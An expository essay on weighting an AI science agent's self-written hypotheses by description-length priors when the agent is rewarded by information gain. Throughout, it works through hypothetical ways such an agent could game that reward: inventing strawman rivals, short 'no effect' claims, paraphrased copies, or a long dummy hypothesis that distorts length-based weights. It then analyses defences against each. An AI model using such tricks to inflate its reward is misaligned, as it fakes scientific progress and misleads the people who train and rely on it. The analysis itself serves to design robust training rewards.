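# Description-length priors when the rewarded agent writes the hypotheses

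## How a hypothesis's length becomes its credence

A description-length prior is a rule for assigning credence to a hypothesis before seeing any evidence, based only on the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis in some stated language. In its standard form, each extra bit halves the credence. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this idea in 1964, and Jorma Rissanen turned it into a practical statistical method, minimum description length, from 1978 onwards. Both were trying to make Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler explanation, precise enough to calculate with.

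Such a prior could be used to train AI agents that do science. These agents list several rival hypotheses, propose an experiment, see the result and revise the list. Rewarding experiments that tell the rivals apart is attractive because good experiments do this, but the agent writes the rivals, so it can earn the reward by listing a hypothesis that nobody believes (a strawman rival) and proposing the experiment that refutes it. A possible remedy is to weight each rival by a credence, meaning the probability that the scoring rule assigns to it, and to let that credence fall with the rival's length.

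### A loop that runs on disagreement

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, describe a working loop of this kind. A small language model proposes candidate laws in batches, up to twenty in all. A larger model reads them together with the data so far and writes a primary hypothesis, some alternates, and the regions of the experimental space that look worth searching. The program then scores possible experiments within those regions. If K candidates predict the values f₁(x) to f_K(x) for experiment x, the score is

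Δ(x) = standard deviation of log₁₀ f₁(x), …, log₁₀ f_K(x)

The program sends high-scoring experiments to a simulated laboratory, periodically refits the candidates to the enlarged data, and starts the next round. Once refits on resampled data agree closely enough, it switches from separating the candidates to refining the leading one.

On NewtonBench, a set of physics laws altered so that a model cannot recall them, the loop recovered the correct symbolic form 67.6% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the best competing method. When Kabra and colleagues stopped choosing experiments by disagreement, performance dropped substantially on all three of their benchmarks. So choosing experiments by disagreement works well when the hypotheses are written in good faith.

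But Δ contains no credences. Suppose two candidates predict 10 at some setting and a third predicts 10,000. The base-10 logarithms are 1, 1 and 4, and their standard deviation is 1.41. At a second setting, the first and third candidates predict 10 and the second predicts 20, so the standard deviation is 0.14. The first setting scores ten times higher however implausible the third candidate is, and it would score higher still if that candidate's prediction there were more extreme.

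This does limited harm in LLM-AutoSciLab itself. The program discards expressions that fail to run or give mostly meaningless values and, more importantly, nobody trains the models on Δ. A strawman there wastes an experiment but brings the model no reward, so the model would have an incentive to write one only if someone used the score as its reward.

Methods in this line of work commonly give each model an equal vote. *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) chooses experiments on simulated learners by comparing pairs of models. It measures how much better each model predicts its own behaviour than the other does, then averages the results over all pairs with equal weight. Such methods descend from query by committee, in which a learner requests the data point on which a committee of models disagrees most. Both methods screen the models first. Query by committee requires them to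 be consistent with the data so far. *ATLAS* fits small neural networks to the data under a penalty for complexity, then samples them with a preference for those that predict held-out experiments well, so a deliberately weak model is unlikely to be included.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to play Twenty Questions. This setup is closer to the exposed case because the model being trained also supplies the hypotheses. At each turn it samples possible answers, a filter drops those that contradict earlier replies, and the model is rewarded for how well its question divides the remaining candidates, which all have equal weight. Equal weights are a fair approximation when the secret is one everyday object among many, but scientific hypotheses usually aren't equally plausible.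 Two other features weaken the incentive to write candidates that raise the reward. Training reinforces the questions and not the sampled candidates, which shift only because the same network writes them, and the model earns a second reward for guessing the secret. An agent rewarded for its hypotheses and experiment together, with no answer key, would have neither protection.

### Two ways to pay for information

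The rewards in this literature mostly go back to a proposal by the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. Write w(h) for the credence of hypothesis h before the experiment, and p(y | h, x) for the probability that h gives to result y of experiment x. The whole list then gives y the probability

p(y | x) = Σ w(h) · p(y | h, x), summing over h

and Bayes' rule turns each old credence into a new one:

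w′(h) = w(h) · p(y | h, x) / p(y | x)

The realised information gain is the distance from the old credences to the new ones, in bits:

G(x, y) = Σ w′(h) · log₂ [w′(h) / w(h)], summing over h

Statisticians know this distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The expected information gain is its average over the possible results, computed before anyone knows which will occur:

EIG(x) = Σ p(y | x) · G(x, y), summing over y

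Hartmann and colleagues instead define the gain from a single result as the fall in Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out the credences are. The two definitions give the same gain on average but can differ for individual results. Their gain can be negative, because a surprising result that weakens a confident belief can raise the entropy, whereas G is never negative.

Suppose an agent has three hypotheses. A is its favourite, B is a serious rival and C is a strawman, and each predicts yes or no with certainty. Only C predicts yes in experiment 1, and only B predicts yes in experiment 2.

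Certain predictions make the formulas much shorter. A result eliminates every hypothesis that ruled it out and scales up the survivors in proportion. If the survivors held a total weight s beforehand, the realised gain is log₂(1/s). With equal weights of one third, experiment 1 leaves A and B standing with probability 2/3 and C alone with probability 1/3, so its expected gain is

(2/3) · log₂(3/2) + (1/3) · log₂ 3 = 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits

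Experiment 2 splits the list in the same proportions, so it also scores 0.918 bits. The scoring rule therefore rewards refuting the strawman as much as testing the serious rival.

The agent is not indifferent, because it knows that C is false. If the trainer rewards realised gain, experiment 1 yields log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits every time. If the trainer rewards expected gain, it yields the full 0.918 bits, because the scoring rule still gives C a one-in-three chance of being true. Either way, nobody has learned whether A or B is more likely, and the agent can write a new false hypothesis in the next round, or many at once. If a list contains two serious hypotheses and thirty strawmen, all equally weighted, a single experiment that refutes the strawmen realises log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

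Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) show in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* that the expected reward equals the average realised reward, provided that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the current credences. A strawman breaks this condition, because C is not actually true a third of the time. The condition roughly holds in their own work, also on Twenty Questions, because they fixed a list of 200 animals with equal weights before training and took the hidden targets from that list. Their realised reward is log [p(y | h*, x) / p(y | x)], where h* is the true hypothesis. When predictions are certain, this equals the same log₂(1/s), but computing it requires knowing h*. The trainer of a guessing game can therefore use this reward, but a laboratory can't, because nobody there knows h*.

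In that setting, Kriz and colleagues found that the expected reward trained better questioners on animals, plants and countries, though not on celebrities. The gains fit the fact that averaging removes the luck of individual results. A poor set of hypotheses can also spoil the reward without anyone gaming it. When the team trained a model against a deliberately bad list of 100 mammals, it earned almost nothing for asking whether the animal was a mammal, and it ended up worse than the untrained model on everything else. Even on mammals, it did worse than a model trained on a broader list.

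Weighted selection of experiments already exists in practice. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) have a language model write each hypothesis as a sentence plus a short Python program, start from a prior that favours short sentences, and pick the experiment with the highest expected information gain. On Zendo, a game in which players work out a hidden rule by building arrangements of coloured shapes, their system predicted human players' answers better than a Bayesian learner designed for that game. They too use the gain only to select experiments and don't train the language model on it.

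### From bits to probabilities

Suppose hypotheses are strings of 0s and 1s, and each string gets a weight of 2^-length. There are 2^n strings of length n, so the strings of each length have a total weight of 1. Since there is no limit to the length, the weights add up to infinity instead of 1.

A prefix code solves this. It is a code in which no codeword begins another, for instance 0, 10, 110 and 111. Anyone reading the stream 0110111 can cut it into 0, 110 and 111 without needing spaces. Adding 11 to the code would spoil it, because a reader who had seen 11 could not tell whether the word was finished. What the code gives up is room for short words, and the Kraft inequality states how much:

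Σ 2^-L ≤ 1, summing over all codewords, where L is the length of each

The proof uses a fair coin, tossed repeatedly, with the results written as bits. The chance that the sequence starts with a particular codeword of length L is 2^-L. No codeword begins another, so the sequence can start with at most one of them, and their probabilities therefore sum to at most one. In the small code above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no fifth codeword can be added. Hypotheses written in ordinary text form a prefix code if each one ends in a stop symbol that occurs nowhere else.

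Lengths in a prefix code can therefore serve as probabilities, possibly with some probability left over. Dividing by the sum over the hypotheses on the list gives credences that add up to one:

w(h) = 2^-L(h) / Σ 2^-L(h′), summing over every h′ on the list

Probabilities can also be converted into lengths. For any probability distribution P over hypotheses, there is a prefix code that gives each hypothesis h a length of log₂(1/P(h)), rounded up to whole bits. Choosing a language for measuring length therefore amounts to choosing a prior.

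*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) does the full calculation for a class small enough to enumerate. The class holds 177,591 programs that generate sequences of three symbols: constant sequences, repeating patterns with a period of two to five, and rules that compute the next symbol from the last one or two. The sum of 2^-length over all the programs is 0.8208, which is within the Kraft inequality's limit of one. Dividing each program's 2^-length by this sum gives its prior probability. The simplest program has roughly 117,000 times the prior probability of one that is just under 17 bits longer.

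*Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) starts from the weight 2^-length but replaces it with a simplicity score between 0 and 1 that decreases linearly with the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). This penalizes long hypotheses less, but the score no longer corresponds to a code, so it isn't a probability derived from a length.

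### Adding the data, and Solomonoff's sum

A prior is a starting point, and the same currency of bits can also measure how well a hypothesis fits the evidence. Imagine sending somebody the results of past experiments. One way is to send a hypothesis first and then the data, encoded with its help. The total cost is

L(h) + L(data | h), where L(data | h) = log₂(1 / P(data | h))

This is the two-part code, and the basic version of minimum description length picks the hypothesis that makes the total smallest. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest awards a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and its *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* describes the two ways to do badly. A "hypothesis" that stores the whole dataset reduces the second part to zero, but the first part is then as long as the data. A hypothesis that treats every possible dataset as equally likely is very short but doesn't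 compress the data, and good explanations lie between these extremes. The weighting of the two parts also matters, because if each bit of hypothesis counts as only half a bit, the hypothesis that memorises everything wins.

For example, a 20-bit hypothesis might give each yes-or-no result a probability of one half, while a 22-bit hypothesis gives 0.9 to whichever result it predicts. After ten results, nine of which match the longer hypothesis's predictions, encoding the data takes 10 bits under the shorter hypothesis and 9 × 0.152 + 3.322 = 4.69 bits under the longer one. The totals are 30 and 26.69 bits, so the longer hypothesis is now favored at odds of about ten to one.

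Bayes' rule gives the same odds. Two to the power of minus the total length is 2^-L(h) · P(data | h), the prior times the probability of the data under the hypothesis. This product is proportional to the new credence, so the hypothesis with the shortest two-part code is the most credible under a description-length prior. If a hypothesis predicts with certainty, the second part of its code has zero length until a prediction fails and infinite length afterwards.

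Solomonoff's theory goes further and keeps every hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace it to two old maxims that seem to conflict: Epicurus's advice never to discard a theory that fits the observations, and Occam's advice to discard all but the simplest. Solomonoff's compromise was to keep them all and weight them by simplicity. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, with its programs written in a prefix code. The probability of seeing data that begin with x is

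M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p), summing over all programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Feeding the machine coin tosses in place of a program gives the same number, since a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^-ℓ.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives an equivalent version in terms of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν gets the weight 2^-K(ν), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The prediction is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions under these weights. No machine can carry this out, because even if it keeps finding shorter programs for a hypothesis, no general procedure can establish that the latest is the shortest. A scoring rule for a real agent therefore has to use L(h), the length of what the agent wrote, which can be far above the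 minimum.

### Why shorter might mean likelier

Three arguments support giving the shorter of two hypotheses more credence. The first is that infinitely many hypotheses have to share a total credence of one, so credence must eventually shrink along any list of them, and length is a natural way to order the list. (This does not show that a 20-bit hypothesis deserves more credence than a 22-bit one.) The second is that a long hypothesis has more pieces that someone could have adjusted after seeing the data, so its agreement with the data is less impressive. The third is Hutter's proof that a predictor using the weights 2^-K makes a total error limited by the complexity of the true environment, and that no other prior with a short program improves on this bound by more than a constant. The no-free-lunch theorems, however, imply that no method of prediction beats any other when averaged evenly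 over every possible world. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that the contradiction is only apparent, because the even average consists almost entirely of worlds of patternless noise, in which nobody could learn anything. A defender of Occam's razor has to assume that our world is not one of these, which seems reasonable, and anyone who does science already assumes it. But this assumption supports only a general preference for simplicity, not the choice of a particular language in which to count the bits.

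To be useful for scoring an agent's experiments, the prior doesn't have to find the truth. It only has to assign low credence to hypotheses that nobody believes. It does so to the extent that strawmen have longer descriptions than serious rivals. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and some strawmen, such as "nothing ever changes", are very short.

### The example with lengths

Suppose the three hypotheses do behave in the convenient way, and that A takes 20 bits to write, B takes 22 and C takes 26. The lengths are invented, but only their differences affect the credences, because a common factor cancels when each weight is divided by the sum. Multiplying each weight, 2^(−length), by 2^26 gives 64 for A, 16 for B and 1 for C, a total of 81. The credences are 64/81 = 0.790, 16/81 = 0.198 and 1/81 = 0.012.

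In experiment 1, which separates C from the other two, the survivors hold 80/81 of the weight if C fails and 1/81 if C is right:

(80/81) · log₂(81/80) + (1/81) · log₂ 81 = 0.018 + 0.078 = 0.096 bits

In experiment 2, which separates B, the corresponding shares are 65/81 and 16/81:

(65/81) · log₂(81/65) + (16/81) · log₂(81/16) = 0.255 + 0.462 = 0.717 bits

| Payment in bits | Experiment 1 (tests C) | Experiment 2 (tests B) |
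|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, equal weights | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Expected gain, length prior | 0.096 | 0.717 |
| Realised gain if the tested rival fails, equal weights | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Realised gain if the tested rival fails, length prior | 0.018 | 0.317 |
| Realised gain if the tested rival is right, equal weights | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Realised gain if the tested rival is right, length prior | 6.340 | 2.340 |

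The serious experiment now earns about seven and a half times as much reward as the frivolous one. If the agent already knows C is false and receives the realised gain, its reward for the frivolous experiment falls even more steeply, from 0.585 bits to 0.018. The agent receives 6.340 bits only if its supposed strawman turns out to be true, and that discovery would deserve the reward.

An agent with time for both experiments expects the same total reward in either order, because expected information gains add up. Experiment 1 followed by experiment 2 yields an expected 0.096 + 0.713 bits, and the reverse order yields 0.717 + 0.092. Both come to 0.809, the entropy of the three credences. Other measures of how far beliefs have moved lack this property. Information gain gives a larger reward for one experiment that reveals strictly more than for a string of small updates. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards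 Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares four rewards for belief updates and finds that two of them, based on the Hellinger and absolute distances between old and new beliefs, can reverse this ranking.

The same sum shows how much adding a strawman, C, increases the reward the agent can expect. With only A and B on the list, the length prior gives them credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent can expect to earn at most 0.722 bits by distinguishing them. Adding C raises that maximum to 0.809 bits, an increase of 0.087. Under equal weights, adding C raises the maximum from 1 bit to 1.585.

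## Turning lengths into weights over the agent's own list

In the example above, lengths were measured in bits, and each bit halved the credence. A real agent writes in words or tokens, so someone has to decide how much each extra word or token lowers the credence. This rate matters as much as the count itself, and the systems built so far use very different rates.

### What ten extra words cost

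Piriyakulkij and colleagues convert a hypothesis's length into a weight in three different ways in a single paper. For hypotheses about categories of numbers, the weight is e^-n, where n is the number of words. In Zendo it is 1/n², and in a set of list-processing puzzles it is 1/length. The coding argument gives a fourth conversion, since a code that treats each of 100,000 possible tokens as equally likely needs log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits per token.

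The table compares a hypothesis of length 20 with one of length 30 under each rule, ignoring the difference between words and tokens. The last column assumes that the list contains only these two hypotheses and that the experiment is certain to refute one of them.

| Weight | Penalty for the extra ten, in bits | Odds in favour of the shorter | Expected gain from separating the two, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
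| 1/length | 0.585 | 1.5 | 0.971 |
| 1/length² | 1.17 | 2.25 | 0.891 |
| e^-length | 14.4 | about 22,000 | 0.0007 |
| 16.6 bits per token | 166 | 10^50 | practically 0 |

With equal weights, the gain would be 1 bit. So under the first two rules, the agent earns almost as much reward for refuting a long-winded strawman as it would with no length prior. Under the last two, it earns almost none for testing any rival that is a sentence longer than the favourite, however serious the rival is.

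The rules also differ in how they treat long hypotheses, because the relative weight of two hypotheses depends on the difference between their lengths under the exponential rules and on the ratio under the other two. Under 1/length, a 200-word hypothesis gets only 1.05 times the weight of a 210-word one, so an agent that writes long hypotheses can add a clause while losing little weight.

Only the last rule corresponds to a prefix code. With a weight of e^-1 each, the 100,000 single-token texts alone add up to about 37,000, while the Kraft inequality allows a total of at most one. Dividing by the sum over a finite list still gives credences that add up to one, but the argument linking length to probability no longer supports them.

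One can move smoothly between steep and gentle rates by dividing every length by a constant T, called a temperature, before computing the weight:

w(h) ∝ 2^(−L(h)/T)

At T = 1 this is the standard prior, and as T grows the weights approach equality. Statisticians call this tempering. The rule e^-length is the 16.6-bit code at a temperature of 11.5, and odds of 2.25 for ten extra tokens would require a temperature of about 142. *ProbeAudit* (2026), a test of how well AI systems select experiments, uses the same formula but replaces length with a score for fit to earlier observations. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, counts free parameters instead of words. A model with C free parameters gets a prior weight of e^(−λC), and Murphy tunes λ on held-out data, with zero as the default. Tuning λ this way is sensible when the aim is good prediction, but it is less clear that the same value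 would keep strawmen from raising the agent's reward.

The conversion from length to weight also determines how much evidence it takes to offset a difference in length. Piriyakulkij and colleagues initially assume that one example in a hundred carries the wrong label, so each example that contradicts a hypothesis divides its weight by 99 relative to one that fits it, a penalty of 6.6 bits. Under e^-length, a hypothesis could make up for one contradiction by being about five words shorter. Under 1/length², it would have to be ten times shorter. At 16.6 bits per token, less than half a token is enough, and it takes 26 contradictions to overturn a ten-token advantage. At a high temperature, the prior penalises length so weakly that a hypothesis that memorises the data loses little weight for its length.

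Piriyakulkij and colleagues aimed to model how people learn, so their results don't settle which rate is best. In the list puzzles, people watched a hidden algorithm turn one list of numbers into another and predicted its next output. Across 250 algorithms, the system matched average human accuracy far better with five proposed hypotheses per example than an earlier program-search model did with 500,000. On 70 of 100 algorithms, it also came closest to the human learning curves.

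The number task tested whether the order of examples matters. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep to it when multiples of three follow. If 31 comes late, they tend to settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The system reproduced both effects. When it tracked 20 hypotheses instead of 70, it also reproduced the stronger anchoring of people who were distracted. In Zendo, giving the system more computation eventually made it less like the human players. A shopping assistant built on the same principle asked more informative questions than ordinary prompting did, but its hypotheses were products from a fixed list. Weights that fall slowly with length may well describe how people judge hypotheses, but none of these experiments rewarded people or machines for writing bad ones.

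### A scale that depends on the longest entry

*Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, by Josh Barber and colleagues, measures each hypothesis against the others on the list, which avoids having to choose a penalty per word. The test problems come from Mini-ARC, a collection of puzzles on five-by-five grids of coloured cells. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

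A program first picks out the objects in the grids. GPT-4 then writes six hypotheses, each with a description of the overall change and a further description for each object. If L_min and L_max are the token counts of the shortest and longest hypotheses on the list, then

simplicity(h) = 1 − (L(h) − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

The program multiplies this by the hypothesis's accuracy, the fraction of cells it predicts correctly in the training examples, and divides by the sum of these products over the list to get the hypothesis's credence. The hypotheses then vote on the colour of each cell in the new grid, weighted by their credences. For comparison, Barber and colleagues ran Bayesian model averaging, which starts the hypotheses with equal credence and then weights each one by the probability of the data under it.

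The paper reports three tasks. In the first, where objects stretch up in some columns and down in others, the length-weighted vote got 64% of the cells right and the Bayesian average got 48%. In the second, where objects move to the centre, both got 100%. The third used the alternating columns again, with twenty hypotheses instead of six, and the length-weighted vote got 60% and the Bayesian average 64%. Each grid has 25 cells, so the length-weighted vote led by four cells in the first task and trailed by one in the third, which is too little to favour either method. The Bayesian average improved from 48% to 64% when the number of hypotheses rose from six to twenty, although the paper says both methods did worse.

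Barber and colleagues put more emphasis on confidence. In the second task, the length-weighted vote gave the central cells probabilities of 0.80 to 0.82, while the Bayesian average gave at least 0.96. They consider the lower probabilities better calibrated. But both methods were right on that grid, so the more confident forecast was the better one there. Calibration is also hard to judge from three grids.

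The caution comes largely from using accuracy where Bayes' rule uses a likelihood, and probably has little to do with Solomonoff. A hypothesis that predicts 90% of cells correctly gets 1.5 times the credit of one that predicts 60%. This ratio stays the same after a thousand examples, whereas a ratio of likelihoods grows with every cell, so accuracy does little to offset the advantage a wrong hypothesis gets from being short. In the centring task, a hypothesis that the shape rotates by a quarter turn received a weight of 0.183 under the length-based score and 0.033 under the Bayesian average.

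Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the tokeniser, the prompt and the quality of GPT-4's list. If a rewarded agent wrote the list, the rescaling formula would create a further problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. For example, three equally accurate hypotheses of 30, 40 and 50 tokens have simplicity scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, so their credences are 0.667, 0.333 and 0. If the agent adds a dummy hypothesis of 530 tokens, the range grows from 20 tokens to 500. The original three scores become 1, 0.98 and 0.96, and the dummy scores 0.

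The credences of the first three are now 0.340, 0.333 and 0.327. Suppose the 50-token hypothesis is a strawman. An experiment that distinguishes it from the other two had an expected gain of zero before the dummy was added. Its expected gain is now 0.911 bits, almost the 0.918 it would have under equal weights. The dummy doesn't need to be plausible, because its own weight is zero. This doesn't work under 2^-L, because adding a hypothesis leaves the ratios between the others unchanged.

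The formula is also erratic on short lists. Two hypotheses that differ by one token score 1 and 0, and two of equal length make it divide zero by zero. The program seems to have departed slightly from the formula, which gives the longest hypothesis a weight of zero. The lowest published weights in the second and third tasks are 0.021 and 0.008, perhaps because of a small floor, which would not stop the dummy from working.

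### Strawmen that are shorter than their rivals

A fixed scale in bits still leaves the short strawmen. Suppose the agent replaces the 26-bit strawman of the running example with "no effect", which takes 18 bits, while its favourite A still takes 20 and the serious rival B takes 22. Multiplying each weight by 2^22 gives 4 for A, 1 for B and 16 for the strawman C, so the credences are 0.190, 0.048 and 0.762. Experiment 1, which tests C, now has an expected gain of

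(5/21) · log₂(21/5) + (16/21) · log₂(21/16) = 0.493 + 0.299 = 0.792 bits

Experiment 2, which tests B, has an expected gain of only 0.276 bits, so the length prior makes the frivolous experiment nearly three times as rewarding as the serious one. An agent that knows C is false does even better if the trainer rewards realised gain. Refuting C then yields log₂(21/5) = 2.07 bits, compared with 0.585 under equal weights, because the scoring rule assigns about three quarters of the credence to a claim that the agent can refute whenever it wants.

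Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. The weights keep the same order at any temperature, so C remains the most credible hypothesis on the list. The expected information gain from testing C rises at first, reaching one bit at a temperature of about 2.9, where C holds half the credence. It then falls towards 0.918 bits, the gain when all the weights are equal.

The obvious repair is to use what the laboratory already knows. If earlier results contradict "no effect", the scoring rule should update the weights on them by Bayes' rule before it pays for anything new. Suppose that A and B gave each of several earlier, noisy measurements a probability of 0.9 and C gave each a probability of 0.1. Every such measurement divides C's weight by nine relative to the others. If the next experiment is decisive, as before, the figures are:

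| Earlier results against C | Credence of C | Expected gain from testing C, in bits | Expected gain from testing B, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.276 |
| 1 | 0.262 | 0.830 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.233 | 0.706 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.720 |

One contrary result makes testing C slightly more rewarding, but after two the serious experiment is well ahead. C had only a two-bit advantage over A in this example, and each contrary result removes 3.17 bits. A strawman ten words shorter than the favourite would lose its advantage after five such results under e^-length, and after 53 at 16.6 bits per token.

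Some systems weight hypotheses by the data alone. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes families of equations and a numerical program fits them. All families start with equal weight, so their credences depend only on the model evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over a family's possible parameter values. Murphy points out that model evidence penalizes complexity, because a flexible family spreads its probability over many datasets that never occurred. The loop had the lowest prediction error on all four benchmarks tested. A length prior adds little once there are enough data for the evidence to separate the families.

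Early in an investigation, there are too few measurements to outweigh the lengths. Before the first measurement, every hypothesis has the same likelihood, so the weights depend only on the lengths. An agent that can choose its own questions could keep returning to this point by moving each round to an unmeasured variable, where "no effect" is short and no recorded data contradict it. The scoring rule can't ban such hypotheses, since "no effect" is often what a good experiment should test, for instance in a drug trial. Whether "no effect" is a serious hypothesis depends on background knowledge that neither its length nor the recorded data contain. *ProbeAudit* includes a stress test for a related situation, in which a wrong mechanism looks favourable at first and the system has to overturn it with a limited number of experiments.

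### One hypothesis written many times

An agent can also raise a strawman's total credence by listing it repeatedly in different words. With the original lengths of 20, 22 and 26 bits, C had a credence of 0.012 and testing it had an expected gain of 0.096 bits. If the agent writes C in sixteen paraphrases of 26 bits each, together they weigh as much as one hypothesis of 22 bits. Their combined credence is one sixth, and the experiment that refutes all sixteen at once has an expected gain of 0.650 bits. In general, k copies weigh as much as one hypothesis that is log₂ k bits shorter. A strawman ten words longer than its rival would need 22,000 copies to match the rival's weight under e^-length, but two copies are more than enough under 1/length.

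Language models produce near-copies even without an incentive to do so. Among the twenty hypotheses in the third task of Barber and colleagues, at least six are variations on the idea that an object fills its column from top to bottom. None of them has a weight above 0.081, but their weights sum to 0.411. Physicists face the same problem when they average over theories. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) gives the example of ten models, nine of which share nearly all their physics without the person averaging them knowing it. If all ten fit the data equally well, those nine together get 90% of the weight in the average.

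Edward George's *Dilution Priors* (2010) proposes a remedy for this. It considers a regression in which one possible predictor, X₁, is distinct and all the others are nearly identical. There are then only four substantially different models: neither kind of predictor, X₁ alone, the others alone, or both. A reasonable prior gives each a probability of 1/4. But a prior that is uniform over all subsets of p predictors gives the model with X₁ alone a probability of 1/2^p, which anyone can make as small as they like by adding more near-copies of the others. A dilution prior prevents this by first giving a whole cluster of similar models a reasonable share of the probability and then dividing that share among the members, as *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes the method.

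For written hypotheses, the natural cluster is the behaviour class, the set of hypotheses that make the same predictions on a given set of experiments. The scoring rule runs every hypothesis on those experiments and merges the ones that agree. The merged class should get the weight of its shortest member, so that further copies add nothing. If the rule added up the members' weights instead, an agent writing its own list would keep the whole advantage of the sixteen paraphrases. Solomonoff's sum does add up all the programs that produce the same output. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) also adds up the members' weights, which is reasonable when the programs are samples from a language model that nobody rewards for writing them.

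Exact merging misses hypotheses that are almost the same. The agent could write "C, but only below 90 degrees" and "C, but only below 91 degrees", which fall into different classes if the set of experiments includes a test at 90.5 degrees. George discusses a prior that accounts for degrees of similarity by making each model's weight proportional to the sum of its distances from the others. Three equally distant models get a third each. If two of them become identical, they get a quarter each and the third gets a half.

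George's prior favours an isolated model over models with close neighbours, which is right when the isolated model is a good idea that nobody else had. When a rewarded agent writes the list, the isolated hypothesis may well be the strawman, since a claim with absurd predictions is far from everything else. Two serious rivals that differ only subtly would then lose credence to it. The prior makes sense for removing copies, but a scoring rule should probably apply it only within groups of close neighbours and compare the groups by length and data.

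Another statistical method, stacking, chooses the combination of models that best predicts held-out data. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes it as "immune to model duplication". But a stacking weight measures how useful a model is in a mixture, not the probability that the model is true, so the information-gain formulas don't apply to it.

### Rivals missing from the list

Credences over a list add up to one even if the true hypothesis is not on it. Yuh and colleagues say that their probabilities hold only within the current pool, and that further measurements cannot by themselves add a missing family to it.

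*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the danger with a food inspector. She believes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. The probability of this is 10^-10 for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so if she began undecided, the odds are now more than three million to one that the kitchen is careless. But neither hypothesis made the result likely. She then thinks of a third hypothesis, that somebody contaminated the test strips and every test will come out positive. If all three had started with equal credence, the third would now have 99.97%. Even with a starting credence of one in a thousand, it would have about 86%.

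So a very high credence within a list can mean very little. The reward also can't reveal an omission, because information gain measures only shifts in credence among the listed hypotheses. Under equal weights, an agent that replaces a serious rival with a strawman can earn as much as before. A length prior reduces the reward for this swap if the strawman is long, but not if it is short. Murphy's system has a separate check that helps, which prompts the language model for new candidates when the best current model predicts the data badly. The inspector's five positive dishes would have triggered such a check.

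A more formal answer is to reserve some credence for hypotheses that nobody has written down. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested this in 1970. He assigned the reserved credence to a "catch-all hypothesis", which is that none of the listed hypotheses is true. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, its prior comes out of the catch-all's share, and the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. John Earman called this "shaving off".

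The reserve limits how much reward the agent can collect from strawmen. Without one, the agent can refute an 18-bit strawman, write another and collect the same reward every round. Suppose instead that all hypotheses added after the start share a fixed reserve of 0.1 of credence, which never refills. If the agent uses it on strawmen and refutes each in the next experiment, the realised gains total at most log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits over the whole investigation. A new hypothesis that turns out to be true still produces a large realised gain, because its starting credence is low.

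The limit is looser if the trainer rewards expected gain. A single strawman with a credence of 0.1 yields an expected 0.469 bits, but splitting that credence equally among ten strawmen yields 0.808 bits in total, and splitting it further yields even more. A minimum credence for entry, or a limit on the number of new hypotheses, would prevent this.

How the reserve treats old data matters. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that a limited reserve of prior credence does not guarantee that predictions converge on the truth, even after the true hypothesis is on the list. This is because new hypotheses can be written to fit data already observed. Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has been tossed ten times. The true hypothesis gives a typical sequence of results a probability of about 0.04, while a hypothesis written afterwards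 can give it a probability of 1. With a prior of only one in 200, the new hypothesis then has a posterior probability above 10%. An endless supply of such hypotheses can distort the predictions forever, even if each gets only half the prior of the one before.

A length prior at T = 1 offers some protection that their general setting lacks, because storing past results makes a hypothesis longer and so lowers its weight. This protection largely disappears when each extra bit lowers the weight only slightly.

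Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to treat old evidence as neutral. They assign all past data the same probability under a new hypothesis as under the existing mixture, so the hypothesis starts with the credence it drew from the reserve and can gain more only from new results. With this rule and a fixed reserve, they prove that once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, predictions of the next result converge to that hypothesis's predictions with probability one.

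If the agent writes strawmen, this solution conflicts with the repair for short strawmen. "No effect" has a low credence only because old results contradict it, and under the neutral rule those results would no longer count against it. A compromise would give each new hypothesis the lower of its own likelihood on the old data and the mixture's. Old evidence could then count against a new hypothesis but not for it. Sterkenburg and de Heide do not consider this rule, but it appears compatible with a simpler version of their proof, which requires only a limit on the total credence that new hypotheses receive on entry. The drawback is that the inspector's hypothesis of contaminated strips would gain no credence from explaining the five positive dishes, and she would have to test a sixth.

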